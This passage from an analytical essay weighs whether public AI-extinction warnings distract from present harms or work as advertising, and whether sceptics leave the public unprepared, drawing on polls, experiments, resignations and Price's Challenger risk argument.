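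Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It gives little support to the claim that warnings have taken institutions' attention from present harms, but the warnings of September 2026 were louder. Data centres, Lennard's own example, were still prominent in major political races three weeks after her article, according to Ortutay and Sanders, so the warnings had not pushed that issue aside by then.

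### Do warnings sell AI?

The advertising claim depends first on whether warnings make AI seem more capable. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but buyers care about a different kind of capability. Someone may believe AI could help design a pathogen and still not trust it to do the accounts. Participants in the second study also said how powerful they thought AI was, which would be a more direct test, but the published article doesn't discuss their answers.

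The experiment by Hou and colleagues is more relevant to what buyers want to know. Articles about catastrophe lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society but didn't change their combined answers about AI replacing people such as doctors and teachers, so the articles made AI look more dangerous but not more useful.

No experiment seems to have measured whether warnings make people use AI or pay for it, but Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI offers a clue. He found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, and the advertisements he describes offer help with organising book clubs, writing children's fan letters and composing eulogies. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, companies would probably hint at it in their advertisements. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, illustrates how poorly such warnings work as a sales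 pitch with an imaginary salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks food perfectly but paralyses its owner and might do something worse.

Smith's joke is about households, but a company might react differently. A manager who hears that AI is becoming superhuman may buy it because she fears a competitor will adopt it first, even if the idea of superhuman AI frightens her. A test of the advertising claim should therefore include people who buy software for firms.

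Low trust in AI companies' leaders also counts against part of the claim. Quinnipiac University found at the end of September 2026 that only 3% of Americans trusted these leaders a lot. If executives hoped that warnings would make them look responsible, there is little sign that it worked. But people can distrust a chief executive and still believe that his product is powerful, so the poll is weaker evidence about how capable people think AI is.

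Investors could respond differently from the public. The Nasdaq share index fell 1% on Monday 14 September, after the executives had called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell. The fall is weak evidence against the claim that the warnings were meant to push up share prices, because share indexes often move by 1% in a day and investors may have been reacting to the proposed slowdown, which would delay profits, rather than to the talk of extinction.

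Over longer periods, investment and warnings have risen together. Serazio notes that an open letter called for a pause in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars went into AI. Seymour observes that the warnings haven't hurt business, and Serazio reports that by October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused investment to rise. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since a successful product would attract both investment and worry. Investors can also try the product themselves instead of relying on warnings to judge what it can do.

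A better test would be to send investors the same description of an AI company, with or without an extinction warning from its founder, and ask how much they would invest. If such warnings advertise AI, investors who see the warning should offer more.

### Who gives the warnings

The motives of the people giving warnings matter only to the stronger charge that companies spread fear to sell. Many of them have little to gain. Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely, and Stephen Hawking was a physicist with no AI product to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had lost prominent staff over safety before Coxon left.

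Coxon's case is less clear-cut because current employees supported him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says this support distinguishes his case from earlier resignations. Seymour thinks Anthropic approved Hubinger's statement. Approval would show that the company tolerated the message, but it could have done so for many reasons, including that its leaders agreed.

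Companies also have an interest in playing down danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies did so for years. In 2024, whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting officials to safety risks, which would make little sense if the company wanted to advertise danger. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, dismissed many forecasts about AI as speculative and wanted attention on current problems. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of his financial interest would have to discount Clegg's reassurance for the same reason.

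The psychologist Gary Marcus offers a more useful way to judge insiders. He thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he defends Coxon against attacks on his character. Marcus considers Coxon well placed to say what people at the two companies believe, but thinks some of his other claims are outside his expertise. This distinction addresses Ball's complaint about expertise without assuming that anyone has a commercial motive.

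### The worry that sceptics leave people unprepared

People who fear extinction make the opposite charge, that calling AI overhyped leads the public and governments to prepare too little. The philosopher Huw Price makes the best argument for this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), which starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

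His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, had predicted that the seals could fail. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster, while NASA's engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

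Under Price's rule, anyone who dismisses the danger of AI must be very confident. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A sceptic who thinks that figure is a thousand times too high still puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, ten times the risk NASA's managers said they would accept for a crew of seven. Price recognises that the rule could forbid almost anything if people invent a large enough catastrophe. He answers that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny, but sceptics dispute those probabilities, so his answer won't satisfy them.

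Price's rule is advice on how to act under uncertainty, not evidence that books such as *AI Snake Oil* have made anyone less prepared. To meet the standard applied to the distraction claim, his side would need evidence that sceptical texts lower people's estimates of the danger, and that people with lower estimates then do less about it.

There is only slight evidence that sceptics' books lower people's estimates of the risk. Counterarguments seemed to do so in an early AI Impacts poll, but no experiment has tested the books themselves. It also seems doubtful that lower estimates would weaken support for ordinary safety rules. Far more Americans support independent safety standards than think extinction likely, and in Engagious's focus groups people backed government testing whether or not they feared catastrophe. A loss of support is more plausible for measures that make sense only if superintelligence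 is dangerous, such as an international limit on owning AI chips.

Some sceptics also recommend action. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies that can withstand catastrophes of any origin, and Bender and Hanna want tighter control of the companies. By contrast, Donald Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax and opposed a slowdown. But he cited competition with China as his reason for opposing it, so there is no sign that the sceptics persuaded him.

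One experiment could test both whether warnings distract from present harms and whether scepticism leads to underpreparing. Researchers would have people read a warning, a sceptical article or an unrelated article, then give each person $10 to divide among a group that fights biased AI, a group that works on preventing AI catastrophe and an animal shelter. Readers of the unrelated article might give $3, $2 and $5, respectively. If readers of the warning gave $2, $3 and $5, the extra dollar for preventing catastrophe would have come from the group that fights biased AI, which would support the distraction claim. If they gave $3, $3 and $4, it would have come from the shelter. If readers of the sceptical article gave only $1 to preventing catastrophe, that would be the first direct evidence that scepticism leads to underpreparing.
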